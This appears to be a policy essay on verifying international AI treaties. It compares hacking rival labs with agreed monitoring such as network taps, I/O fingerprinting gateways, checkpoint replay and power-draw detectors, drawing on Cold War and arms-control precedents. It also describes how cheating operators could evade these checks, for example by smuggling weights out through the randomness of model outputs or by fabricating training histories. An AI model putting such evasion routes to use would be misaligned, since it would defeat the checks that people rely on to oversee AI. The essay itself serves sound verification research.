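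Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. This would be an argument for tolerating theft by weaker states, which goes far beyond verification because the thief would want the model weights themselves. It is hard to imagine an American president defending that policy to the companies that own the weights.

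A state that is weaker at hacking could try to compensate by recruiting employees at the stronger side's labs, but a rule that tolerated only cyber intrusion would not cover this recruitment. The weaker state could also reject the bargain and improve its own labs' security. That would reduce its losses whatever the other side did, though under MAIM's logic the other side might ask what it was hiding.

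## What Cold War spying did to the arms race

The United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other for more than forty years while both built nuclear weapons. Their history is the best evidence about whether spying calms rivals, although hardly any of that spying involved computers. For each episode, the questions are what the spies collected, what decision followed, and whether leaders would have made it anyway.

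### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans believed it would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. This supposed "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. The Soviets had tested an ICBM and Khrushchev boasted about producing more, but this was thin evidence because nobody in Washington knew how many were ready to fire.

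According to *Closing the Missile Gap* (CIA, 1975), a chapter of an internal history, the CIA scheduled three major estimates for late 1959 because the White House and Congress were worried. Two of them projected the number of Soviet launchers, which matters more than the number of missiles because a missile cannot be fired without a launcher. They also started a long dispute with the US Air Force over how large the Soviet force would become and how fast it would grow.

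A 1961 summary of the CIA's views shows how far apart the estimates were. The Air Force had put the Soviet force at 200 launchers in mid-1961 and 700 in mid-1963, while the Army and Navy had estimated 50 and 200 for the same dates. The CIA now thought the mid-1961 figure was probably nearer 50 to 100.

In September 1961 a new national estimate reduced the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The estimate, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, attributes this "sharp downward revision" to new information. Much of that information came from CORONA, a satellite that returned its film to Earth in a canister. President Eisenhower approved the CIA programme in February 1958, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The first twelve attempts to reach orbit or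 return film failed, as *Satellites, Spy* recounts, and the first success came in August 1960. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who began spying for the United States and Britain in 1961, also contributed by reporting that Khrushchev was exaggerating.

The Air Force still dissented. It thought about 50 launchers likely, a quarter of its earlier figure but at least twice everyone else's, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21*. One of its four reasons was the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy", which was little evidence of how many missiles the country had.

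The photographs clearly changed the estimates, but their effect on American weapons is less certain. President Kennedy had already sped up missile production in early 1961, before the revision, and he did not reverse course afterwards. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Air Force commanders had wanted considerably more, so the new estimate probably helped officials hold the number down.

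The revision may also have made Moscow more anxious. In October 1961 a senior American defense official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was far ahead. Some historians think the announcement was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year. The link is plausible but unproven, since he had other reasons, including defending Cuba.

### Counting launchers for SALT

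Satellites had a clearer effect on the SALT agreements of 1972. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a history from a Vienna research centre, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) confirm that neither agreement had any other means of verification, so Washington could hardly have signed without a way to count Soviet launchers from outside. President Johnson told an audience in 1967 that satellite photographs had shown that earlier American guesses were far off, and that the United States had been building things it did not need.

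SALT therefore required good intelligence. It also came about because both governments wanted to save money and the Soviet force had by then grown large enough for Moscow to accept a freeze.

The agreements also mainly limited what satellites could count. A photograph shows a silo, but not how many warheads are on the missile inside. SALT did not limit the number of warheads, and both countries added thousands during the 1970s. An AI treaty that relied on satellites to check a cap on large data centers might similarly push developers towards better algorithms.

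### Good photographs, bad conclusions

American missiles came to carry several warheads partly because of a mistake about Soviet defences. In the 1960s American satellites photographed new Soviet missile sites near Tallinn, Estonia. Some analysts, especially in the armed services, thought the sites could shoot down ballistic missiles, but they turned out to be defences against aircraft. The United States responded to missile defence by putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile, so that there would be too many to intercept.

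The Tallinn sites helped officials justify these warheads, but they probably did not cause the decision. The Soviet Union really was building missile defences around Moscow, and American planners also wanted to hit more targets without buying more missiles. By the time analysts settled the argument about Tallinn, the programme no longer depended on the answer. The United States deployed the first missiles with these warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later.

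Soviet officers drew an equally alarming conclusion from their own satellite pictures. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former officials recall seeing American silos that had little overhead protection and stood close together near their control centre. The high command reasoned that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike. Virtually everyone interviewed said they had thought the United States was preparing one. These recollections show that accurate photographs can frighten people who already expect the worst, but they don't show that the pictures led to any particular Soviet weapon.

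In 1976 the CIA ran an experiment that isolates this problem. The agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside critics examine the same evidence that its own analysts had used. The panel, known as Team B and led by the historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and the ability to win a nuclear war. When it found no evidence of a new kind of Soviet submarine detector, it suggested that the Soviets might have already deployed one.

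Team B's report reached the press and helped those who wanted more weapons and distrusted arms control. Its effect on policy is hard to judge because the Soviet Union was in fact modernising its missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) attributes the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s largely to this modernisation and the growing sense of vulnerability it caused. In that account, Team B was one source of the feeling. A CIA review in 1989 found that even the agency's regular estimates had exaggerated the speed of Soviet modernisation.

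The Team B dispute was about Soviet intentions, so more intelligence would not have settled it. A similar dispute could arise over AI. Even if American hackers copied a Chinese lab's complete job records, analysts might still disagree about whether a large run was meant for a commercial model or a military one.

### The stolen bomb

Spying can also help a rival build the weapon. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, passed a detailed description of the plutonium design to Soviet intelligence. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied that design. Historians commonly think espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without it, and the main difficulty was producing the plutonium.

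In September 1949 an American plane collecting air samples over the Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. The test was a major reason for his order. How much espionage contributed is harder to judge, since a later Soviet test, in 1951, might have led to the same decision.

The test also coincided with the end of an early attempt at international control. Mayhew and colleagues recount that a UN commission debated where inspectors could go and what they could measure, but stopped functioning after the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power. The talks were already deadlocked, so Fuchs at most hastened their end.

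Atomic espionage is the closest Cold War parallel to copying model weights, but stolen weights would be more useful. A lab with enough chips could run a stolen model almost at once, while Soviet engineers needed years and huge factories to turn the stolen design into a bomb.

### Looking for signs of a first strike

In 1981 Soviet intelligence went on alert for an American surprise attack. The alert came with a collection programme called RYAN, which Fischer (1997) describes in a study published by the CIA. The National Security Archive (2018) quotes instructions that made reporting on Western plans for a first strike the agents' "main objective".

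The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, worked on the programme with the KGB until 1989. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents 233 pages of translated Stasi documents and explains that Moscow feared a "decapitation" strike, which would kill its leaders before they could retaliate.

RYAN was a poor way to detect a coming attack. Officers abroad had to report suspicious signs, such as lights burning late in government offices, whether or not they believed them. Their superiors could then treat the number of reports as evidence. The KGB also used a computer program to compare the strength of the two sides. According to Business Insider's summary of a declassified American report, this program helped convince Soviet leaders that they were vulnerable.

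In November 1983, NATO's Able Archer exercise rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. According to that American report, Soviet officials suspected that the exercise was cover for a real attack, and the United States missed nearly every sign of how seriously they took it. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* disputes the popular story that Able Archer brought the world close to nuclear war. The National Security Archive disagrees and treats the confrontation as an example of a dangerous readiness to fire first.

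Part of this quarrel comes from treating two claims as one. The Stasi files and the KGB's instructions are good evidence for Fischer's conclusion that the fears were largely genuine. It is much less certain whether the Soviet leadership seriously considered striking first in November 1983, because Western historians have seen little of what the leaders said to each other. RYAN probably added to Soviet fear but did not create it, since the officials who set it up were already afraid.

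Other spying in the same period shows how easily intelligence collection could look like an attack. Jeffrey Carney, an American airman who spied for the Stasi, later described a planned operation in which American fighters would fly threateningly close to Soviet airspace. History News Network's *American Stasi spy tells his story* recounts that the planners wanted the Soviets to start their emergency procedures so that American listeners could record them. Carney had only hours to warn the other side. This is one man's account, and he had reason to present his betrayal of his country as peacemaking.

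A better-documented spy seems to have had a calming effect. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, told the British about RYAN, and they passed it on to the Americans. President Reagan took a more conciliatory tone towards Moscow in January 1984. Some historians credit Gordievsky's reports, but Reagan was also running for re-election that year and had begun to feel more secure about American strength.

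### Getting inside command systems

The closest Cold War case to a hidden implant is an American programme called Canopy Wing. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes it as an alleged electronic warfare programme of the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The information comes from East German intelligence. The United States kept the programme secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily, and they may have done so in the mid-1980s.

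A secret programme can neither deter nor reassure a target that doesn't know about it. If a spy reveals the programme, the target learns that its rival has been preparing to disable its forces and has to wonder what else the rival has found. Nobody has shown that Canopy Wing changed Soviet policy, but discovering it is unlikely to have reassured a government already running RYAN.

Green and Long have better evidence about submarines. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would make them quieter. After a spy ring told Moscow, the United States needed years to recover some of the ability it lost. This tracking is also the main case in Green and Long's later article on secret military capabilities. Holmes (2020), discussing that article in *Article Review 145*, notes that Soviet submarines eventually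 retreated to protected waters near home as Western tracking improved and their own missiles gained range. Both sides spent heavily on this contest, but it is hard to separate the effects of spying from changes that better missiles would have caused anyway.

Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that states are more likely to reveal a capability when a rival would struggle to counter it, or when they could replace it. Access to a rival's network is usually easy to counter, because a lab can change its passwords in an afternoon. Green and Long give the example of 1983, when the United States published intercepted Soviet radio calls to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. Revealing the intercepts made sense because changing the radio procedures would have been expensive, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an overhaul.

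### The U-2 and the lost summit

The American U-2 flights that the Soviet Union ended in 1960 had produced reassuring photographs, which showed no sign of mass missile deployment. The photographs strengthened Eisenhower's doubts about the missile gap, though he could not explain why without admitting to the flights. He had earlier proposed "open skies", under which each country could photograph the other from the air, but Moscow had refused. *The Need to Know*, a contemporary article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, presents secret reconnaissance as a necessary alternative, because poor intelligence brings "unwarranted fears" and miscalculation.

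Soviet radar had tracked the flights almost from their start in 1956. The Soviets protested privately, but they could not shoot down planes that flew so high and did not want to admit it publicly. For nearly four years, both governments in effect kept the flights secret from the public.

On 1 May 1960, a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 spy plane, and the pilot survived. Washington first claimed that it had been a weather plane. Khrushchev then revealed that he had the pilot, but suggested that Eisenhower might not have known about the flight. Eisenhower took responsibility anyway. When the leaders of the four main powers met in Paris two weeks later to discuss Berlin and disarmament, Khrushchev demanded an apology. Eisenhower would say only that the flights had stopped and would not resume, and the summit collapsed.

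The U-2 shootdown certainly caused the 1960 Paris summit to collapse as it did. It is doubtful that it prevented an agreement, since the two sides were far apart on Berlin and Khrushchev may already have expected little from the meeting.

The U-2 flights are the most awkward case for anyone who wants governments to tolerate hacking openly. The Soviets tolerated the flights silently while they could not stop them and neither government admitted to them. That toleration ended after the United States publicly admitted to the flights, even though the photographs had been accurate and had made Eisenhower less worried. Khrushchev could ignore a violation that nobody talked about, but ignoring it became much harder once the American president defended it as necessary.

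### Three inspections or seven

This atmosphere helped prevent a ban on nuclear tests. By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were bargaining over how many times a year each could inspect the other's territory. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that Khrushchev offered three inspections and Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about the inspection procedures. Inspectors were needed because seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake.

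Neither figure rested on a scientific calculation. If instruments recorded, hypothetically, 100 doubtful tremors a year, inspectors who chose at random would reach 3% of them under the Soviet offer and 7% under the American one. A state that tested once would probably escape detection either way. In practice, inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors, which improves the odds, but how much depends on how well a cheater can disguise a test. American opponents of the ban pointed out that exploding a bomb in a large cavity would muffle it. Daley accepts that the effect was real but stresses that its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions.

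Moscow still suspected that inspectors would spy, and the two sides gave up on inspections and left underground tests out of the treaty. Mayhew and colleagues say that the parties relied on national technical means to check the ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. Both countries kept testing underground for more than twenty-five years.

Fear of espionage was an important reason for this gap, but not the only one. Washington might have accepted three inspections if it had been willing to take more risk, and some senators would have opposed a complete ban whatever the number. Still, the episode is an early example of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. The result was a treaty that left out the tests only an inspector could confirm.

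### Satellites and war since 1950

The American political scientists Erik Gartzke and Bryan Early tried to measure the effect of satellite spying statistically in a 2021 study, which they summarise for the Lowy Institute. They combined data on which countries had reconnaissance satellites with data on military disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. They found that countries with satellites were less likely to come under attack in a major dispute, after allowing for differences in power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

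They argue that an attack loses much of its appeal without surprise. An attacker who knows that satellites are watching its troops has to expect a prepared defender. Satellites can have this effect because they work in the open, and an army is hard to hide even when the target knows it is being watched.

The result supports the idea that distant observation makes war less likely, but it doesn't show that satellites slowed the arms race, because the study measured attacks, not weapons. Nuclear weapons could also explain the result. For most of the period few countries had such satellites, and most of those countries also had nuclear weapons, which deter attacks. Controlling for power and alliances helps, but it is hard to statistically separate the effects of two advantages held by the same few countries.

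In January 2022, the two researchers argued in Good Authority that Russia could not surprise Ukraine with a conventional invasion and that this might make Putin hesitate. Russia invaded the next month. The invasion is a hard case for their argument, but one war does not refute a tendency across sixty years, and they had noted that satellites show what an army is doing but not why. Gartzke and Early later wrote that satellite pictures were helping Ukrainian soldiers prepare for Russian attacks, which is a real benefit, though a smaller one than preventing the war.

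The Lowy article does not extend this argument to hacking. It uses cyber espionage as a contrast, because a target that discovers an intrusion fixes the flaw and the spy loses access.

### Did it matter how the spies got in?

The Cold War cases do not divide neatly into calming observation from a distance and alarming penetration.

| Case | Method | Effect on the rivalry | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
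| Missile gap, 1961 | Satellites, with help from a human spy | Calmed Washington, may have alarmed Moscow | Strong for the estimates, moderate for the number of missiles |
| SALT, 1972 | Mainly satellites | Made limits on launchers possible | Strong |
| Multiple warheads | Satellites | Helped to justify new weapons | Moderate |
| Team B, 1976 | No new collection | Strengthened the case for a build-up | Weak to moderate |
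| Soviet bomb, 1949 | Human spies | Brought forward the Soviet bomb | Strong |
| RYAN, 1981 onwards | Agents and a computer program | Reinforced Soviet fears | Moderate, and disputed for Able Archer |
| Canopy Wing | Planned interference with command systems | Unknown | Weak |
| U-2, 1960 | Flights over Soviet territory | Reassured Eisenhower, then wrecked the summit | Strong for the collapse, weak for what it cost |

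Satellites contributed to the two clearest successes, but also to the fears about Tallinn and American silos. Penkovsky and Gordievsky, who spied on their own government for the West, probably calmed Western officials. So whether the news was reassuring depended more on what the spies found, and on what their superiors expected them to find, than on the method they used.

The method of spying mattered more for how the target reacted when it found out. The Soviet Union accepted American satellites once it had its own, and the two governments eventually agreed by treaty to protect them. Nobody proposed similar protection for spies such as Klaus Fuchs. Discoveries of spies and spy planes led to arrests, expulsions and a ruined summit, and usually ended the collection.

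This record is also badly skewed. A weapon that a government decided not to build leaves fewer documents than a crisis, so historians probably undercount the cases in which spying kept the peace. Spies who were never caught are missing from the record. Most papers of the Soviet leadership and the KGB remain closed, while the Stasi's files are open because East Germany collapsed, so evidence about Soviet thinking often comes through an ally that may have misunderstood it. China's records are even less accessible. These episodes also come from essentially one rivalry, in which both sides had enough nuclear weapons to make war unattractive regardless of how much they knew.

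The Cold War offers no test of openly tolerated spying inside secret installations, because neither superpower ever openly agreed to leave the other's spies in place there. Satellites came closest to open toleration, but hacking differs from them in the ways that seem to have mattered most. A hacker in a lab's network might steal a working copy of the model, which a satellite cannot do with a missile it photographs. A hacker can also commit sabotage, so a lab that found one would be facing something more like Canopy Wing than satellite photography.

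Eisenhower could promise in Paris to end the U-2 flights partly because a replacement was on the way. CORONA satellites returned their first film three months later, and American analysts could soon see more of the Soviet Union than the U-2 had shown them. A government whose hackers were caught in a rival's lab could not switch to satellites, because the lab's job records can't be seen from orbit. It would need the rival's help to keep seeing those records.

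## Agreed remote access to data center networks as a substitute

A rival could agree by treaty to give that help. Under agreed remote access, the inspected state accepts a monitoring connection into a data center network and knows that the verifier is reading its records. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think spying and satellites reveal too little about what a state's computers are doing, and they expect more from cooperative measures.

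### What a host could offer

The simplest arrangement is an account that lets a foreign inspector read a cluster's job records but not open, copy or change anything else. It needs no new equipment. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access of this sort can often make up for technology that isn't ready. But the host could still falsify the records before the inspector reads them.

Signed logs are harder to alter. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and four co-authors describe chips that would sign a certificate for each job, confirming which code and data produced which result. The verifier would have to trust the chip, which its rival may have designed. The technology is also immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the security features in Nvidia's chips as better suited to checking work on a single chip than to certifying a whole frontier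 training run.

A host could also let the verifier attach its own sealed devices to the cables, or re-run a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. One of the Baker team's designs includes both measures.

### One design, step by step

Baker's team proposes six layers of verification, each of which should eventually be able to catch large violations without the others. Three are technical (security features inside chips, taps on the network, and sensors such as power meters). The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The network taps come closest to replacing a hacker. Suppose Chinese inspectors are checking an American data center:

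1. The American operator declares its jobs, including the code, data and model that each one used.
2. The two governments agree on a tap, a device that copies data passing between servers. Both countries use the same simple, open-source design. The Americans scan the taps for hidden parts and take a random sample of them to pieces.
3. Inspectors fit the taps and seal them so that tampering would show.
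4. Each tap records random samples of the traffic, including kernels, the small programs that the chips execute. It can't keep everything, because at 100 gigabytes per second it would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds.
5. The samples go to a trusted cluster. The Chinese supply and operate its computers, while the Americans control the building, search people on their way out and limit how much information leaves.
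6. The cluster re-runs some of the kernels to confirm that they do what the operator says. It then checks whether the declared jobs, and nothing else, could have produced the recorded traffic.

A related test checks whether a declared training run happened. During training, labs save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them, and compares the result with the second checkpoint. A cheater might still invent a training history that passes. Random starting weights and a random order for the data make this much harder, but Baker's team warns that researchers have done little testing of these defences and may not have thought of every attack.

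The design should detect large undeclared jobs on known clusters, and declared jobs that were really something else, but not small jobs. The weights, code and customers' data stay in buildings that the host guards. If inspectors could confirm the purpose of 97% of the chip-hours that 20,000 chips provide in a month, 432,000 chip-hours would remain unconfirmed. At the chip speed assumed earlier, that allows about 6 × 10^23 operations a month. A cheater using only these hours would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in the second month, but would need about 16 months to reach 10^25. Baker's team accepts that devices outside the chips suit only agreements that can tolerate such errors.

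The taps would also miss traffic between chips in the same server. Those connections carry terabytes per second over proprietary hardware, which the manufacturers would have to redesign to allow tapping. If the traffic is encrypted, the taps are useless unless the operator shares the keys inside the trusted cluster.

None of this is ready yet. Baker's team says that matching the traffic to the declared code, as the sixth step requires, is an unsolved problem. Precise coverage might require one device per chip, and Nvidia alone shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. Harack and colleagues say that states cannot yet verify rules on data center computing but could after five years of serious effort.

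### What engineers built and tested in 2026

The most relevant new design for a treaty moves the tap to the data center's connection with the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that fingerprints everything entering or leaving. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the data. Later the verifier picks fingerprints at random, and the operator must submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would expose it 96% of the time (1 − 0.999^3200).

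An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the gateway sends to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only fingerprints are leaving without having to trust the verifier's electronics.

The gateway makes the results of a forbidden computation hard to get out, but does not stop the computation. An operator could still hide data in the randomness of an AI model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, 200,000 chips answering questions at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They think more predictable software could nearly close this gap. They have not built the gateway, but expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

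Power sensors have come further. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip running a small model and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained a detector only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among query-answering work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

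The detector's weak point is the recording of permitted work. If an operator manages to run training during the recording, the detector can later miss hidden training without raising any alarm, so inspectors would have to control that session closely. A power reading also can't confirm that the declared work ran at all, as *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) points out, so that needs a separate check, such as re-running the work. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a method that combines behavioural fingerprints of a model with occasional replays, on models of up to 2 billion parameters. They developed it to check researchers' claims, not treaty compliance.

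Two companies are assembling such parts. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot with network taps and re-computation on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Both companies have an interest in optimism, but Amodo's progress tracker rates four parts of the re-computation system as not on track, according to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. These include the security of the servers that would do the re-running and assurance that the taps are properly installed. Attack tests on that system have not started.

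### What missile and nuclear inspectors agreed to

States have accepted continuous monitoring of sensitive sites before. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Up to thirty American inspectors at a time lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like a banned missile's, so the Americans checked vehicles leaving the plant that were big enough to carry the banned type, and later X-rayed the missile canisters. They had no right to enter the factory. In 1990 the Soviets sent several missiles out unscanned during a dispute over the X-ray equipment, but the two governments settled the dispute, and the monitoring lasted its full thirteen years, until 2001.

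Cankaya and colleagues' gateway applies the same idea to a data center, monitoring the exit without inspecting the inside. Smuggling is harder to prevent there than at a missile factory, however, because a technician can carry out terabytes on a small drive. The gateway would therefore need guards and searches as well.

Telemetry, the flight data at issue in the SALT II dispute over encryption, is a closer parallel to job records, because the host would normally keep it to itself. The START treaty of 1991 banned most of this encryption and required each side to give the other its recordings, with the information needed to interpret them. New START, signed in 2010, reduced the exchange to at most five launches a year, with each side sharing the same number. The recordings revealed a good deal about a missile but couldn't be used to build one. Job records are similar, whereas sharing model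 weights would hand over the model itself.

The IAEA has the longest experience with remote equipment. It keeps cameras and seals at declared nuclear sites, some of which send encrypted data to its headquarters in Vienna. The cameras are designed to show tampering, and inspectors visit to check them. The agency also examines a plant's design during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker's team suggests doing the same for data centers.

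Iran has shown how such an arrangement can fail. In February 2021 it stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from some of the cameras, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. The agency knew at once that it had lost the footage, whereas a hacker might not notice that files had been doctored. But the agency could not reconstruct what had happened while the footage was missing, and it had no way to put the cameras back.

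### Eavesdropping in Iraq

The worst precedent comes from the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from governments. Iraq hid documents and equipment from it, so from 1996 some inspectors carried radio scanners to overhear the Iraqi units hiding them. This spying served the inspections. In 1998 the United States took over much of the eavesdropping with an automatic listening device in UNSCOM's Baghdad offices. Scott Ritter, the American inspector who had led the search for concealed weapons, complained that UNSCOM received little of what the device collected.

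American newspapers reported a more serious abuse in early 1999. UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi factories sent pictures to Baghdad through a chain of relay stations. According to these reports, some of the technicians who built the stations worked for American intelligence and, without UNSCOM's knowledge, hid antennas in them to intercept Iraqi military communications. The US government wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, so the intercepted communications were useful to it whether or not they concerned banned weapons.

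UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, after months of Iraqi obstruction and just before American and British bombing, so the revelations did not end the inspections, but they did make it much harder to argue that Iraq's complaints about spies were only an excuse. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees, not staff on loan from governments. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

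The lesson for AI is uncomfortable because this monitoring had been agreed. The cameras worked as intended, and a check of their pictures would have found nothing wrong. The abuse came from the extra hardware and the people who had installed it.

### A car park in The Hague

In April 2018 four officers of Russian military intelligence flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. They parked a hired car beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that inspects compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The boot held equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks, with an antenna under a coat. The OPCW was then investigating the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England and an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. Dutch intelligence interrupted the operation and put the officers on a plane to Moscow.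 The Dutch government made the case public that October, and Russia dismissed the accusations.

This time the inspectors were the target, and the state behind the attempt was a member of the organisation. An AI inspectorate would be a far more tempting target because it might hold records from every leading lab. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, proposes an AI inspectorate modelled partly on the OPCW, with a monitoring network that would draw on power-grid data, chip exports and patterns of cloud use. Storing more of this data in one place would give hackers more to gain from breaking in.

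### How to build the equipment

The Russian attempt is a strong argument for giving inspectors as little information as possible. A thief who broke into an office holding only fingerprints would learn nothing useful about the models. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper published by MIRI in June 2026, applies this principle to the whole system by requiring that confidential data never leave the monitored facility, even in encrypted form.

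The tap should also be able to send results out but not receive commands, so that the verifier can't switch on a hidden function during a crisis or order hundreds of devices to disrupt a cluster at once. A lab's security team would then have good reason to treat the tap differently from an implant in the scheduler, which might belong to a saboteur.

Both sides should be able to read the source code. Lawfare reports a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties inspected a program together, then ran it on private data they did not show one another. Lawfare argues that people can check code down to the last byte but can't check a human inspector that way. UNSCOM's relay stations support the point about people, but they also show the limit of checking code, because reading the software would not have revealed the antennas.

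Baker's team suggests joint construction to address hidden hardware. But Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, points out that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics both sides could trust, and failed. An engineer can sabotage a chip by slightly changing its chemical composition during manufacture, which is nearly impossible to see even under an electron microscope. He proposes instead that each government rely only on devices it made itself and watch the cables between them.

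This is the more promising approach, since a host can check what leaves a device far more easily than it can prove that the device contains nothing hidden. The host still has to look for radio signals and supervise whoever installs the equipment. Cankaya proposes sensors to detect stray transmissions and inspection teams of mixed backgrounds whose members watch each other, both of which Iraq could have used.

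A treaty would also need a procedure for fingerprints that don't match, since a mismatch may mean cheating, a software bug or a failing memory chip. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that ends in a finding of error or malice. Otherwise a cheating operator could blame every mismatch on the equipment, or a bug could end the treaty even though the operator had complied.

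### Agreed access compared with hacking

| | Agreed remote access | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Lawful within the agreed terms | Disputed, and unlawful in the view of many states |
| Evidence | Both governments know where it came from | The accuser has to protect its source, and the accused can call it a forgery |
| Harm to others | A large store of customers' data, and an inspectorate that attracts spies | Back doors, clean-up costs and exposed customers |
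| Reach | Declared sites, for as long as the host cooperates | Any network the hacker can reach, until eviction |

Agreed access is clearly better than hacking on legal grounds, because the host's consent settles the sovereignty dispute that hacking provokes. It is also better for evidence, because a verifier who finds a mismatch can show it to other governments without revealing a secret source, and can demand the underlying data through the agreed procedure.

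Agreed access has a smaller advantage over hacking in limiting harm to others than it first appears. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the operator must keep a copy of everything that passes through the gateway for as long as the agreement requires. For a chatbot, that includes customers' conversations, and a hacker who got into the store would find years of them. The operator could shorten the period, but the verifier would then have less time to ask questions.

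In theory, hacking can reach more systems than an agreed network tap. It can also surprise the operator, which a tap can't, because the operator knows exactly where the tap is. Random sampling restores some of that surprise, since the operator must commit to all the records beforehand without knowing which ones the verifier will ask for.

### Sites that nobody declared

The main objection to agreed access is that it covers only the sites a state declares. A state could train a forbidden model at an undeclared site, so its rival would go on spying. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared sites from their work, and Baker's team keeps intelligence agencies, including their hackers, as the sixth layer of verification.

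The objection is right that spying would continue, but it is a much weaker argument for hacking declared data centers, because that would not find the hidden ones either. A treaty could therefore forbid the parties to hack declared sites, where agreed access already supplies the records, and leave other espionage, such as hacking chip dealers and power companies, under whatever law now applies. Labs could then treat every intruder as hostile and improve their security without seeming to hide something. Baker's team notes, however, that better security around AI would make cyber intelligence less useful for verification.

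A state might still hack a declared site to check that the taps were giving it accurate data. The temptation would be strongest in the early years, when the equipment was new and confidence in it was low.

Agreed access also makes hidden sites harder to supply. If inspectors account for the chips at declared sites, a cheater can't secretly move them to a hidden site and has to find others. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if a treaty also tracked every new chip from the factory, governments would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could reach hidden sites afterwards.

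The hidden stock would also wear out. Cankaya and colleagues use a rate of one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, taken from Meta's training of Llama 3. At that rate, a secret cluster of 10,000 chips running continuously would have about five failures a day. Technicians could repair many of them, but the rest would need spare parts from a supply chain that inspectors were watching. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a hidden stock too small to matter when the treaty was signed might matter a few years later.
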